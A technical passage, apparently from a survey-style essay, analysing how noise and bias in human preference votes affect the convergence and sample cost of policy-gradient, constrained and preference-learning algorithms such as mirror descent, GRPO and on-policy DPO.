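$$V^{\pi'}(\rho) - V^{\pi}(\rho) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d'}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

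where $d'$ is the share of discounted time that the new policy spends in each state.

To derive the lemma, suppose the agent follows $\pi'$ for the first $t$ steps and $\pi$ from then on. Following $\pi'$ for one more step changes the expected return by $\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[A^\pi(s_t,a_t)]$, because the advantage is the expected gain from taking one different action and then following $\pi$. Summing these changes over all $t$ gives the total change in expected return from replacing $\pi$ with $\pi'$, which is the lemma.

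Now suppose that every estimated advantage is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth and that the new policy takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. The best action's true advantage is never negative, so its estimate is at least $-\varepsilon$. The chosen action's estimate is at least as high, so its true advantage is at least $-2\varepsilon$. By the lemma,

$$V^{\pi'}(\rho) \;\ge\; V^{\pi}(\rho) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

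With the running example's target error of 0.1 and discount factor of 0.9, the guarantee only limits the loss to 2, which is the whole range of returns, so any policy would satisfy it.

A loss of this size is possible. Suppose a state always leads back to itself, and one action earns 0.2 while another earns nothing. The current policy always takes the first action, so its value is 2. Taking the second action once forgoes a reward of 0.2, so its advantage is −0.2. If the estimated advantage of both actions is −0.1, each estimate is within 0.1 of the truth, but the actions appear tied. The new policy could then always take the second action, which would give it a value of 0.

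Limiting the loss to 0.1, or 5% of the range, requires every advantage to be accurate to within 0.005. If each update had to reach that accuracy on its own, the earlier budget of 2.6 million judgements per update would grow about 8,000-fold, to roughly 20 billion.

Smaller policy changes reduce the danger. Kakade and Langford mix the old policy with the new one, so that the agent follows the new policy's choice with probability $\zeta$ at each step. They prove that the mixed policy improves on the old one by at least

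$$\frac{\zeta}{1-\gamma}\left(\bar A - \frac{2\zeta\gamma\, m}{1-\gamma(1-\zeta)}\right).$$

Here $\bar A$ is the average advantage of the new policy's actions over the states that the old policy visits, and $m$ is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage in any single state. Suppose that the new policy gains 0.05 on average but loses 0.2 in its worst state. Switching to it completely could reduce the value. The formula guarantees an improvement only if $\zeta$ is below 1.6%, and the largest guaranteed gain is about 0.002, at $\zeta = 0.8\%$. With such small steps, the new policy does not have to be better in every state. A few bad estimates in rarely visited states do little harm, because a small change hardly affects how often the policy visits them.

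Small policy updates don't help if the policy never reaches the states that matter. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of 50 states in which two actions move the agent left and one moves it right, towards the goal. An agent that chooses at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal, and until it does, the estimated gradient is zero. The true gradient is tiny, so this estimate is very close to it, but it gives no direction for the update. Liu and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem by starting trajectories in every state.

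### Bias persists while noise averages out

The worst-case bound treats every error as if it pointed in the most harmful direction at every update. For the natural policy gradient, we can calculate separately what bias and noise do. The update multiplies each action's probability by an exponential factor:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{\alpha \hat A_t(s,a)}}{Z_t(s)}, \qquad Z_t(s) = \sum_{a}\pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{\alpha\hat A_t(s,a)},$$

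where $\alpha$ is the step size. Take logarithms and average over the actions of an optimal policy $\pi^*$:

$$\alpha\sum_a \pi^*(a\mid s)\hat A_t(s,a) = D_t(s) - D_{t+1}(s) + \ln Z_t(s).$$

$D_t$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ to the current policy $\pi_t$. When we add these equations over $T$ updates, all the divergences cancel except the first and last. If the first policy chooses all actions with equal probability, the first divergence is at most $\ln|\mathcal A|$.

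For a small step, $\ln Z_t$ is close to $\alpha$ times the average estimate under $\pi_t$, plus $\alpha^2/2$ times the variance of the estimates. The noise comes from trajectories and votes that the algorithm collects after it has settled on $\pi_t$. It is therefore independent of both $\pi_t$ and $\pi^*$, and has no effect on the first-order terms on average. By the performance difference lemma, the average shortfall over the $T$ updates is then at most about

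$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\ln|\mathcal A|}{\alpha T} + \frac{\alpha\,(v+\varsigma^2)}{2} + 2\beta\right),$$

where $v$ is the largest mean square of the true advantages, $\varsigma^2$ the variance of the noise and $\beta$ the largest bias. Noise appears only in the middle term, which a smaller step reduces. With the best step size, the first two terms together come to $\sqrt{2\ln|\mathcal A|\,(v+\varsigma^2)/T}\,/(1-\gamma)$, so they shrink as $1/\sqrt T$. The step size has no effect on the bias term.

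For the running example, the table assumes 173 votes per pair, which gives each pair's estimate a variance of 0.63. The value $v = 0.015$ comes from the four-action state with advantages of +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1.

| Updates | Shortfall bound, one pair per estimate | Shortfall bound, 100 pairs per estimate | Added by a bias of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.34 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.077 | 1.0 |
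| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.024 | 1.0 |

One pair per advantage is therefore enough if training lasts long enough and the steps are small, even though a single estimate is off by about 0.8. But the bias of 0.05 allowed by the first budget could lower the return by half its range. Reducing the bias term to 0.1 requires a bias of at most 0.005, which takes 1,728 votes per pair under the bound with tangents.

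The bias is usually far below that bound. If return differences are roughly normal, with a mean equal to the advantage of 0.2 and a variance of 0.5, the inverse link adds a bias of only about 0.0015 with 173 votes. This bias exaggerates the advantage without changing its sign, so it mainly lengthens the update step. Skewed returns, a wrong link function and errors that all evaluators share are more dangerous because they can change which action appears better.

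Noise in the estimates averages out over many updates, as an example with two actions shows. Suppose one action is better by 0.05 throughout training, and each update estimates this difference from one pair per action, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. After $t$ updates, the better action's parameter is ahead by $\alpha(0.05t \pm 0.9\sqrt t)$. The lead due to the true difference reaches twice the standard deviation of the accumulated noise after about 1,300 updates, or after about 13 with 100 pairs per action. A bias of −0.06 would make the estimated difference average −0.01, so the worse action's parameter would steadily move ahead instead.

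A penalty for moving away from the starting policy, common in language-model training, limits this averaging. *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that with exact values and a strong enough penalty, the remaining gap to the best penalised policy shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ at each update. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty, each update also shrinks the effect of all earlier estimates. At the smallest penalty the theorem allows for the running example, an estimate loses 10% of its remaining influence at each later update, so the policy is as noisy as if it averaged about 19 updates equally, however long training continues. A weaker penalty or a smaller step averages over more updates but slows convergence.

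### Convergence with estimated advantages

If the advantages are exact, there is no need for small steps. *Policy Mirror Descent* proves that with a fixed step size $\alpha$ and no penalty, the shortfall after $k$ updates is at most

$$\frac{\alpha\gamma\,\Delta_0 + \ln|\mathcal A|}{\alpha(1-\gamma)\,k},$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the starting shortfall and the average is over the states that an optimal policy visits in the long run. A larger step only improves this bound. With the step size that Liu and colleagues use, $\alpha = 2\ln|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$, or 27.7 in the running example, 185 updates guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1. Each update is nearly a switch to the best-looking action. An advantage of 0.2 multiplies an action's odds against an average action by about 250.

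Liu and colleagues use estimated advantages and add the safety constraint. In each update, $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage in helpfulness plus $\lambda$ times the estimated advantage in harmlessness. They prove that the average shortfall over $T$ updates is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T} + L\sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{M}} + \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma},$$

and that the same expression bounds the average violation of the constraint.

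The first term describes how quickly training converges. It falls as $1/\sqrt T$ because the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ in steps of that order. Without the constraint, the corresponding terms in the proof fall as $1/T$. The second term is the error from the votes, and the third is the error from stopping trajectories after $H$ steps. To keep all three at the order of $1/\sqrt T$, trajectory length must grow as $\ln T$ and the number of votes per pair as $T\ln T$. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with short trajectories and few evaluators and increasing both as training proceeds.

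At a discount factor of 0.9 and without the constraint, the proof multiplies the vote error by $2/(1-\gamma) = 20$. With 64 evaluators per pair, the older bound on the vote error is 3.43, so this term alone is about 69 in a problem where no return exceeds 2. Reducing the term to 0.1 takes about 136 million votes per pair under the older bound, compared with 1,728 under the bound on the bias with tangents. Truncation at 80 steps contributes much less, about 0.017.

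A safety constraint raises these multipliers because errors in estimated harmlessness are weighted by $\lambda$. If some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin of 0.5 and returns lie between 0 and 2, the algorithm allows $\lambda$ to reach 8. The multiplier on the vote error then rises from 20 to 188.

### Noise that the proof overlooks

This bound doesn't contain the number of pairs, $N$. In the proof, $N$ appears only in terms that shrink as $1/\sqrt T$, which come from noise in the estimate used to adjust $\lambda$. The proof leaves out noise in the advantages, which it should also include.

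The proof first bounds the average error of each estimated advantage, $\mathbb{E}[\hat A_t - A_t]$, which measures only bias. It then applies that bound to the sum

$$\sum_a \pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\,\big(\hat A_t(s,a) - A_t(s,a)\big).$$

This step would be valid if the weights were independent of the errors. But the update computes $\pi_{t+1}$ from $\hat A_t$, so the actions it overestimates receive more weight. The sum is therefore positive on average even if every estimate is unbiased. If the noise is independent and normal with standard deviation $\varsigma$, its expectation is

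$$\alpha\,\varsigma^2\left(1 - \mathbb{E}\sum_a \pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)^2\right).$$

Suppose that four actions are equally good, the policy chooses among them equally often, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, as in the first budget. At the step size of 27.7, an overestimate of 0.03 multiplies an action's weight by 2.3. Measured by the estimates, the new policy gains about 0.016 per step over the old one, although the true gain is zero. The later steps of the proof multiply this error by $1/(1-\gamma)^2 = 100$, so a corrected bound would contain an extra term of about 1.6. That term shrinks with more pairs but not with more updates.

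The lemma that relies on this step is false when there is noise but no bias. It states that, apart from bias, each update raises the value by at least a positive multiple of the average of $\ln Z_t$. If every policy in a problem has the same value, no update can change the value. If each pair also has unlimited votes and trajectories run forever, the bias is zero. Returns still vary between runs, and since the exponential function curves upwards, the average of $\ln Z_t$ is positive, so the lemma would require the value to rise.

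The theorem's conclusion may still hold despite this gap. In the example with two actions, the true lead grows in proportion to $t$ and the noise only as $\sqrt t$, so the better action wins at any step size as long as the difference between the actions persists. But advantages can also change as the policy changes, and the published proof does not cover how these changes interact with noise.

Shrinking the step size $\alpha$ as $1/\sqrt T$ repairs the argument, because the calculation in terms of divergences then applies directly and the effect of noise shrinks at the same rate. The policy part of the bound then falls as $1/\sqrt T$ instead of $1/T$, but the constraint already limits the theorem to the $1/\sqrt T$ rate. The smaller step also avoids a mistake in the constants. When the proof applies its improvement lemma, it divides by $1-\gamma$ but leaves the advantage error undivided,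 so its multiplier should be of order $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ rather than $1/(1-\gamma)$. The same squared factor appears in the bound for approximate policy iteration, which large steps resemble.

### What changing the number of evaluators did

Liu and colleagues tested both of their algorithms with 16, 64 and 256 simulated evaluators per pair. They computed each policy's value exactly by solving a system of linear equations, so the measured shortfall contains no evaluation error.

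The advantage-based algorithm improved quickly and then levelled off, and using more than 64 evaluators helped little. Panel size made almost no difference to its constraint violation. The algorithm that compares the current policy with a perturbed copy converged much more slowly, and with 16 evaluators it settled at a markedly larger shortfall. This fits the analysis of that estimator, which multiplies every error in a return difference by $d/\mu$.

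For the advantage-based algorithm, noise is a more likely explanation of the effect of panel size than bias, which is the explanation given in the theorem. With 16 votes on two trajectories whose returns differ by 0.1, the inverse link has a bias of about 0.006 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. With 64 votes, the standard deviation falls to 0.25. If noise was the cause, collecting four times as many pairs with 16 votes each would have helped at least as much as quadrupling the panel. The experiment can't test this because it varied only the number of evaluators.

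### Why safety margins need more accuracy

Averaging out noise over many updates works if only the average policy matters. Chen and colleagues require every policy during training to be safe, so they can't rely on later updates to correct an unlucky estimate.

Their algorithm keeps policies away from the safety limit with a logarithmic barrier. Let $\nu$ be the policy's safety margin, $V_g(\theta) - b$. With one constraint, the algorithm maximises

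$$V_r(\theta) + \omega\ln\nu(\theta), \qquad \text{with gradient} \quad \nabla V_r + \frac{\omega}{\nu}\,\nabla\nu.$$

As the margin approaches zero, the second part of the gradient grows and pushes the policy back from the limit. The best safe policy may lie on the limit, and the barrier keeps the policy away from it too, so the weight $\omega$ has to shrink in proportion to the permitted shortfall $\varepsilon$.

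Chen and colleagues show that the margin can become as small as a constant times $\omega$, and that the error in the whole gradient must stay below $\omega/4$. An error in $\nabla\nu$ is multiplied by $\omega/\nu$, which stays bounded when the margin shrinks along with $\omega$. An error in the margin itself is multiplied by about $\omega\|\nabla\nu\|/\nu^2$, which grows as $1/\omega$. Suppose that the smallest margin is half of $\omega$ and that $\nabla\nu$ has length 0.2. If each error could use the whole allowance, the limits would be:

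| Barrier weight $\omega$ | Smallest margin | Permitted error in the gradient of the margin | Permitted error in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.0031 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.000031 |

Reducing $\omega$ by a factor of 10 therefore requires gradients 10 times as accurate and margins 100 times as accurate. For a final shortfall of $\varepsilon$, gradients must be accurate to order $\varepsilon$ and margins to order $\varepsilon^2$. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes 16 times as many trajectories for the margins at each update and four times as many votes on each trajectory, so it takes 64 times as many judgements in total.

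Estimating a margin is easier than estimating a gradient in that the number of judgements does not grow with the number of policy parameters. This is because the algorithm uses absolute judgements of unperturbed trajectories.

If the algorithm underestimates the remaining margin, it takes a smaller step than necessary, but if it overestimates the margin, it may cross the limit. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the width of the confidence interval from each estimate and choose the step so that no update uses more than half of the remaining margin.

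A guarantee for a whole run also has to cover every update. With three constraints and a 5% chance of failure, covering 2,000 updates instead of one takes only about 2.3 times as many trajectories per update, because the number needed depends only logarithmically on the failure probability.

The theory requires far more accuracy than the algorithm needed in the synthetic experiment, because the proof guarantees only a very small margin. With three constraints, the guaranteed margin is at most about 0.00001 times $\omega$, even under the most favourable values of the proof's other constants. In the experiment, the smallest true margin of any perturbed policy was 0.048.

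In the algorithms of Liu and colleagues, random errors in the margin average out as $\lambda$ adjusts, but bias does not. If evaluators overestimate every policy's safety by 0.05 and the constraint is binding, the policy settles about 0.05 below the required level.

### Errors in a baseline and in a critic

Many policy gradient methods estimate the value function separately and use it to compute advantages. Whether an error in this estimate is harmful depends on how the method uses the estimate.

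A baseline is a number subtracted from the return that depends only on the state. If the baseline in state $s$ is wrong by $e(s)$, every action's estimated advantage shifts by the same amount. *Policy Mirror Descent* notes that replacing $Q$ with $A$ leaves the exponential update unchanged for this reason. A wrong baseline, like the true value, leaves the average gradient unchanged.

Error in the baseline adds variance to the gradient estimate. Suppose the policy chooses with equal probability among four actions with similar values, and returns have a standard deviation of 0.5. A baseline that is wrong by 0.5 then doubles the variance, so the method needs twice as many trajectories for the same precision. If the baseline depends on the sampled action, the average gradient changes too.

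A bootstrapped critic replaces the later part of a trajectory with an estimated value. After one step, the estimated advantage is

$$\hat A(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\hat V(s') - \hat V(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If $\hat V = V + e$, the average error is

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(s')\mid s,a\big] - e(s).$$

Different actions lead to different states, so the first part depends on the action and biases the policy update. The second part is a baseline error, which does not bias the update.

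Suppose the critic overestimates the value of one action's next state by 0.2 and underestimates the value of another's by 0.2. The comparison between the two actions is then wrong by 0.36. In the running example's four-action state, the best action is only 0.2 better than the next best, so this error could reverse their ranking. More trajectories don't correct the error unless they also improve the critic. Waiting ten steps before using the critic reduces the largest such error to 0.14, but adds more noise from the trajectory to the estimate.

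An error that is the same in every value is harmless because it shifts all actions equally. This helps with preference data, which usually don't determine that constant. But a one-step critic needs a reward for each step, so it is used with a reward model learned from the preferences. Methods that train the policy directly on comparisons of whole trajectories have no critic.

A critic may also be accurate for the previous policy but not the current one, because it doesn't reflect a policy update until it has learned from new data. *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) analyses a method that updates the critic alongside the policy, without training it to a set accuracy before each policy update. The paper splits the critic's error into error from accumulated policy changes, which smaller policy steps reduce, and error from random noise, which larger batches of data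 reduce. Earlier analyses relied on a separate loop of critic training between policy updates to keep the critic's bias small.

### Value networks in language-model training

PPO usually trains a value network to predict the eventual reward from a partial response. *VinePPO* (2024) found that, on mathematical reasoning, the network's value estimates for intermediate steps were often inaccurate, and it ranked candidate next steps barely better than chance.

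The paper replaces the value network with Monte Carlo estimates. The language model generates several new continuations from a point partway through a response, and their average reward is used as the value of that point. This is easy for text because the partial response contains everything needed to restart. The method consistently outperformed PPO on several mathematical reasoning tasks. It also reached higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, which suggests that better value estimates do more than help the model fit the training problems faster.

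Monte Carlo estimates are unbiased but can be very noisy. If continuations succeed about half the time, the average of nine continuations has a standard deviation of 0.17. With nine continuations per step, two candidate steps whose success rates differ by 0.1 appear in the right order only about two thirds of the time. With 64 per step, this rises to about 87%. This noise averages out over many updates, but the systematic errors of a value network may not.

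These results come from problems with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the final answer, rather than from human preferences. They show that a value network can be inaccurate even when the reward is known exactly, but they don't measure its accuracy on subjective tasks.

Monte Carlo estimates would also take much more work with human judgements. If a response has ten steps and the method writes nine continuations from each, it must score 90 continuations. A program can do this with almost no effort, but collecting 30 absolute judgements per continuation would take 2,700 judgements for one response. A fitted reward model can score the continuations instead. It also lets the designer test a value network without collecting new votes, by comparing the network's predictions with the average reward-model score of many continuations. This test reveals errors in the value network but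 not in the reward model.

Another way to avoid a value network is to use group averages. In the best-known method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the language model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the group's average reward is the baseline for each response. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 and used it for its R1 reasoning model in 2025, largely on problems with checkable answers.

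This baseline needs only a small group of responses. With a group of eight, subtracting the average reward of the other seven from each response's reward gives differences with only 14% more variance than a perfect baseline would. Including the response's own reward in the average shrinks every estimated advantage by one eighth but doesn't change the direction of the average gradient.

The original form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This changes the direction of the update because it alters the relative weight of different prompts. The division makes the weight of a prompt with a 5% success rate, relative to one with a 50% success rate, about 2.3 times as large.

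A group average also gives every part of a response the same advantage, so a correct step in a failed solution receives the same penalty as the mistake that caused the failure. *VinePPO* reports better results than both PPO and methods that don't assign credit to individual steps. But a group average doesn't use a critic, which could favour the wrong action.

Group averages also work with comparisons, since they need only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Averaging the inverse-link estimates of the reward difference between one response and each of the others gives its advantage over them. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 panels of 173 votes each, or 4,844 judgements per prompt. With a group of two, the method reduces to the earlier gradient estimator that compares two trajectories from the same policy.

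## The total cost of a near-optimal policy

The direct route needs new trajectories and new judgements for every policy update, so the total number of each is the number needed per update multiplied by the number of updates. Both factors grow as the permitted shortfall $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In the running example, guaranteeing an average shortfall of 0.1 takes between 44 million and 1.3 quadrillion judgements, depending on how the algorithm converts votes into return differences and on the method used to bound the error.

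### From one update to a whole run

For the advantage-based algorithm of Liu and colleagues, bringing the bound on the average shortfall down to order $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates, about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ votes per pair (up to a logarithm), and trajectories whose length grows only as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. At each update, evaluators cast $NM$ votes for every state–action pair. Over the whole run, each state–action pair therefore needs

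$$T \cdot N \cdot M \;\sim\; N\,\varepsilon^{-4}$$

judgements, again up to logarithms. Halving the permitted shortfall multiplies the judgements by 16 or slightly more, but the trajectories only by four.

The theorem sets no minimum for $N$, and if the policy moves in small steps, one pair per advantage is enough.

The factor $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for the votes comes from the first bound on the vote error, which falls only as $1/\sqrt M$. With the tangent extension of Chen and colleagues, the bias falls as $1/M$, so about $1/\varepsilon$ votes per pair should be enough and the total should grow as $\varepsilon^{-3}$. This is an inference from combining the two analyses, and neither paper proves it. The bias of Aiyer and Shao's harmonic-sum estimator shrinks exponentially with the number of votes, so by the same reasoning only about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ votes per pair would be needed and the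 total would grow as $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

The table applies the earlier small-step bound to the running example. It assumes one pair per advantage, return differences with a variance of 0.5, no safety constraint and negligible truncation error. Each row splits the permitted shortfall of 0.1 between noise and bias to minimise the number of judgements.

| How votes become return differences | Votes per pair | Updates | Trajectories | Judgements | Growth of judgements |
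|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited share, first bound | 586 million | 57,000 | 2.9 million | 1.3 quadrillion | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
| Tangents, bound on the bias | 5,200 | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 6.7 billion | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
| Harmonic sums | 50 | 22,000 | 1.1 million | 44 million | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Visible rewards | none | 14,000 | 0.7 million | none | none |

Replacing visible rewards with votes raises the number of trajectories by at most a factor of four. Nearly all of the extra work is in the judgements, and the amount depends on how large a panel each pair needs. Even the smallest of these totals is far beyond any real labelling budget. At one judgement per minute, the 44 million judgements for a problem with 10 states would take about 370 people a year of full-time work.

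Reusing labels reduces the number of judgements needed much more than improving the estimator does. With 20 features and nearly evenly matched pairs, about 32,000 labels give a reward model a typical error of 0.05 in a return difference. If the labelled pairs cover both the chosen policy and the best one well, the chosen policy's shortfall should also be below 0.1, using less than a thousandth of the judgements.

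Liu and colleagues' zeroth-order algorithm, which compares the current policy with a slightly perturbed copy, also has a bound. It needs on the order of $d^4\varepsilon^{-4}$ updates, where $d$ is the number of policy parameters. In the theorem, the vote error appears as a square root of $\ln M/M$ in the bound on the shortfall and as a fourth root in the bound on the constraint violation. The fourth root is probably right for both, because the prescribed perturbation shrinks as $M^{-1/4}$ and the smoothing error is proportional to it. Either way, keeping the violation below $\varepsilon$ requires about $d^6\varepsilon^{-4}$ votes per pair, or $N d^{10}\varepsilon^{-8}$ judgements in total. With 40 parameters, $d^{10}$ alone is about $10^{16}$.

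### The price of safety and the price of votes

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues keeps every policy safe during training. Each update reduces the remaining shortfall by a fraction of order $\varepsilon^2$, so the run takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates. To measure the safety margins, each update uses about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ trajectories with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ votes on each. To estimate the gradients, it uses about $d^3\varepsilon^{-3}$ pairs with $d^2\varepsilon^{-2}$ votes on each. The totals are

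$$\text{trajectories} \sim \varepsilon^{-2}\left(\varepsilon^{-4} + d^3\varepsilon^{-3}\right), \qquad \text{judgements} \sim \varepsilon^{-2}\left(\varepsilon^{-6} + d^5\varepsilon^{-5}\right).$$

With visible rewards, a similar algorithm by Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) needs about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ trajectories. Chen and colleagues need the same number in their leading term, and conclude that human feedback adds only the $\varepsilon^{-2}$ votes on each trajectory, for a total of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ judgements. This total relies on a bias that falls as $1/M$. With the first bound on the vote error, each trajectory would need about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ votes, for a total of $\varepsilon^{-10}$.

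The leading terms, which don't contain $d$, are larger than the second terms only at extreme accuracies. Leaving out constants, $\varepsilon^{-6}$ exceeds $d^3\varepsilon^{-5}$ only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/d^3$, and $\varepsilon^{-8}$ exceeds $d^5\varepsilon^{-7}$ only below $1/d^5$. With 40 parameters, these thresholds are about one in 64,000 and one in 100 million. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the second term in the judgement count is about 10 million times the first. This second term comes from estimating gradients by perturbing the policy, which a method with visible rewards doesn't have to do. At any accuracy a designer would ask for, using votes therefore increases the data needed by much more than a factor of $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

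The $\varepsilon$ in these totals is also smaller than the bound it gives on the policy's shortfall. That bound includes the term $\varepsilon \ln\frac{m}{c\,\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$, where $m$ is the number of constraints and $c$ is the tiny constant that sets the smallest guaranteed margin. In the paper's synthetic problem, with three constraints and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is at least 19 times $\varepsilon$. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0045, which makes $\varepsilon^{-8}$ more than 10 billion times larger than it is at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

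Staying safe throughout adds more to the exponent than learning from votes does. For problems with visible rewards and no constraint, *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* lists results for reaching a shortfall of $\varepsilon$. The basic method needs $\varepsilon^{-4}$ trajectories, later methods need $\varepsilon^{-3}$ and $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$, and one that also uses second derivatives needs $\varepsilon^{-2}$, which matches a classic lower bound. These results assume that every change in the parameters noticeably changes the policy's action probabilities. Staying safe throughout raises the best of these exponents from 2 to 6, and learning from votes raises it from 6 to 8. These are all upper bounds, so better algorithms or proofs could reduce the differences.

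### Faster rates from regularisation

Language-model training usually penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. The designer maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)] - \beta_{\mathrm{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective is $\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. Substituting it into the objective gives an exact expression for the shortfall of any other policy:

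$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta_{\mathrm{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Near $\pi^*$, this divergence grows as the square of the error in the policy's parameters. With $n$ labels the parameter error typically falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so the shortfall falls as $1/n$. Halving the shortfall therefore takes twice as many labels, rather than the four times as many needed at a $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

For example, suppose four actions have rewards of 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, the starting policy is uniform and $\beta_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.07$. Underestimating the best action's reward by 0.05 lowers the regularised objective by 0.0019, while an error of 0.025 lowers it by only 0.0004.

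The faster rate applies to the regularised objective, whose best policy isn't the one with the highest reward. With four actions and a uniform starting policy, the expected reward of $\pi^*$ can be up to $\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}\ln 4$ below that of the best action. In the example that limit is 0.097, and the actual loss is 0.018. A weaker penalty reduces this loss but also lets $\pi^*$ differ more from the starting policy, which makes coverage harder.

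### Fresh labels and better coverage

How many more preference judgements poor coverage requires depends on which policy generates the response pairs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun et al., 2026) compares two ways of collecting them. In the offline version, all pairs come from the starting policy. In each round of the on-policy version, the current policy generates a new batch of pairs, an evaluator judges each pair once, and DPO refits the policy to the new labels.

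They assume Bradley–Terry evaluators and a policy of the form $\pi_\theta(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(a)}$ with known features $\phi$. The target $\pi^*$ has parameters $\theta^*$ within a distance $R$ of the starting policy. The coverage number $C(r)$ measures how much more the features can vary under the target than under a policy within a distance $r$ of it. If $C(r) = 100$, there can be a direction in which the features vary 100 times as much under the target as under the worst such policy. In general, $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$.

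If all the labels are on pairs of responses sampled from the starting policy, no method can guarantee a parameter error below $\varepsilon$ with fewer than about $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ labels. The proof uses a starting policy that gives the same response almost every time and a nearly uniform target. Most sampled pairs then contain the same response twice, so their labels carry no information.

On-policy training escapes this limit because each round improves the coverage of the next. Leaving out constants, a round with $n$ labels reduces the distance from the target according to

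$$r_{\text{new}}^2 \approx \frac{C(r_{\text{old}})}{n}.$$

Suppose $C(r) = e^{2r}$ and the starting distance is 5, so $C(5)$ is about 22,000. Three rounds of 22,000 labels each reduce the distance from 5 to 1, then to 0.018, then to 0.007, which is close to the limit of $1/\sqrt n$. Collecting all 66,000 labels from the starting policy would leave a distance of about 0.6. The first batch must be large enough, or the new policy may cover the target no better than the old one.

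The paper's introduction gives the total on-policy cost as about $C(R)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The corollary itself contains a second term:

$$n_{\text{on-policy}} \sim \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}, \qquad n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With the same numbers and an error of 0.1, these expressions give about 86,000 labels on-policy and 2.2 million offline. At an error of 0.01, they give 250,000 and 220 million. As the error shrinks further, both totals grow as $\varepsilon^{-2}$, so offline training needs a constant $C(R)/R^2$ times as many labels, or about 880 times as many here. On-policy training removes the coverage factor from the $\varepsilon^{-2}$ term but not the term itself.

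The theorem's actual constants are very large. If reward differences are at most 2, as for returns in the running example, and there are 20 features, the expression for $r_{\text{new}}^2$ has an extra factor of at least 28 million. The worst-case coverage also grows quickly as the penalty weakens, since $R$ is then about $1/\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}$. At $\beta_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.07$, the upper bound $e^{2R}$ exceeds a trillion. Actual coverage can be far smaller. In the four-action example, no action is more than 3.7 times as likely under the target policy as under the starting policy.

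Kim and colleagues also propose a method whose bound does not depend on coverage. Half of each batch comes from the current policy, and the other half comes from a fixed mix of prompts and responses chosen so that the labels cover every direction of the features. The method then needs two rounds and about $kR^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, where $k$ is the number of features. This error is measured only in directions that vary under the target policy. However, computing the mix requires a separate optimisation for every prompt.

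These results treat a whole response as a single action, so they don't account for trajectory length or uncertain transitions. In the accompanying experiments on practical language-model tasks, on-policy DPO outperformed offline DPO and kept improving from round to round.

If the designer could observe exact reward differences in this linear setting, a finite number of them would determine $\theta^*$ exactly. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ dependence therefore comes entirely from the randomness of the votes.

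### Identifying the best policy

If only the final policy matters, the algorithm can run poor policies during training as long as it learns from them. The problem of finding the best final policy is called best-policy identification, and the usual measure of success is simple regret, the shortfall of the policy chosen at the end. The BSAD algorithm of Zhang, Wei and Ying solves this problem by comparing batches of trajectories.

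Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, use single trajectories and one vote per pair. Their algorithm, PSPL, maintains a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities and another over possible reward weights. An existing set of labelled pairs can provide the starting distributions. Each episode then has four steps:

1. Draw two complete guesses about the environment and the rewards from the current distributions.
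2. Compute the best policy for each guess.
3. Run each policy once and ask an evaluator which trajectory is better.
4. Update both distributions with the vote and the observed transitions.

While the guesses about the environment and rewards still differ widely, the two policies behave differently, so comparing them is informative. The algorithm also keeps the information from every vote and transition in its distributions, whereas the direct route discards its data after each update. At the end, the algorithm returns the best policy for the most probable environment and rewards.

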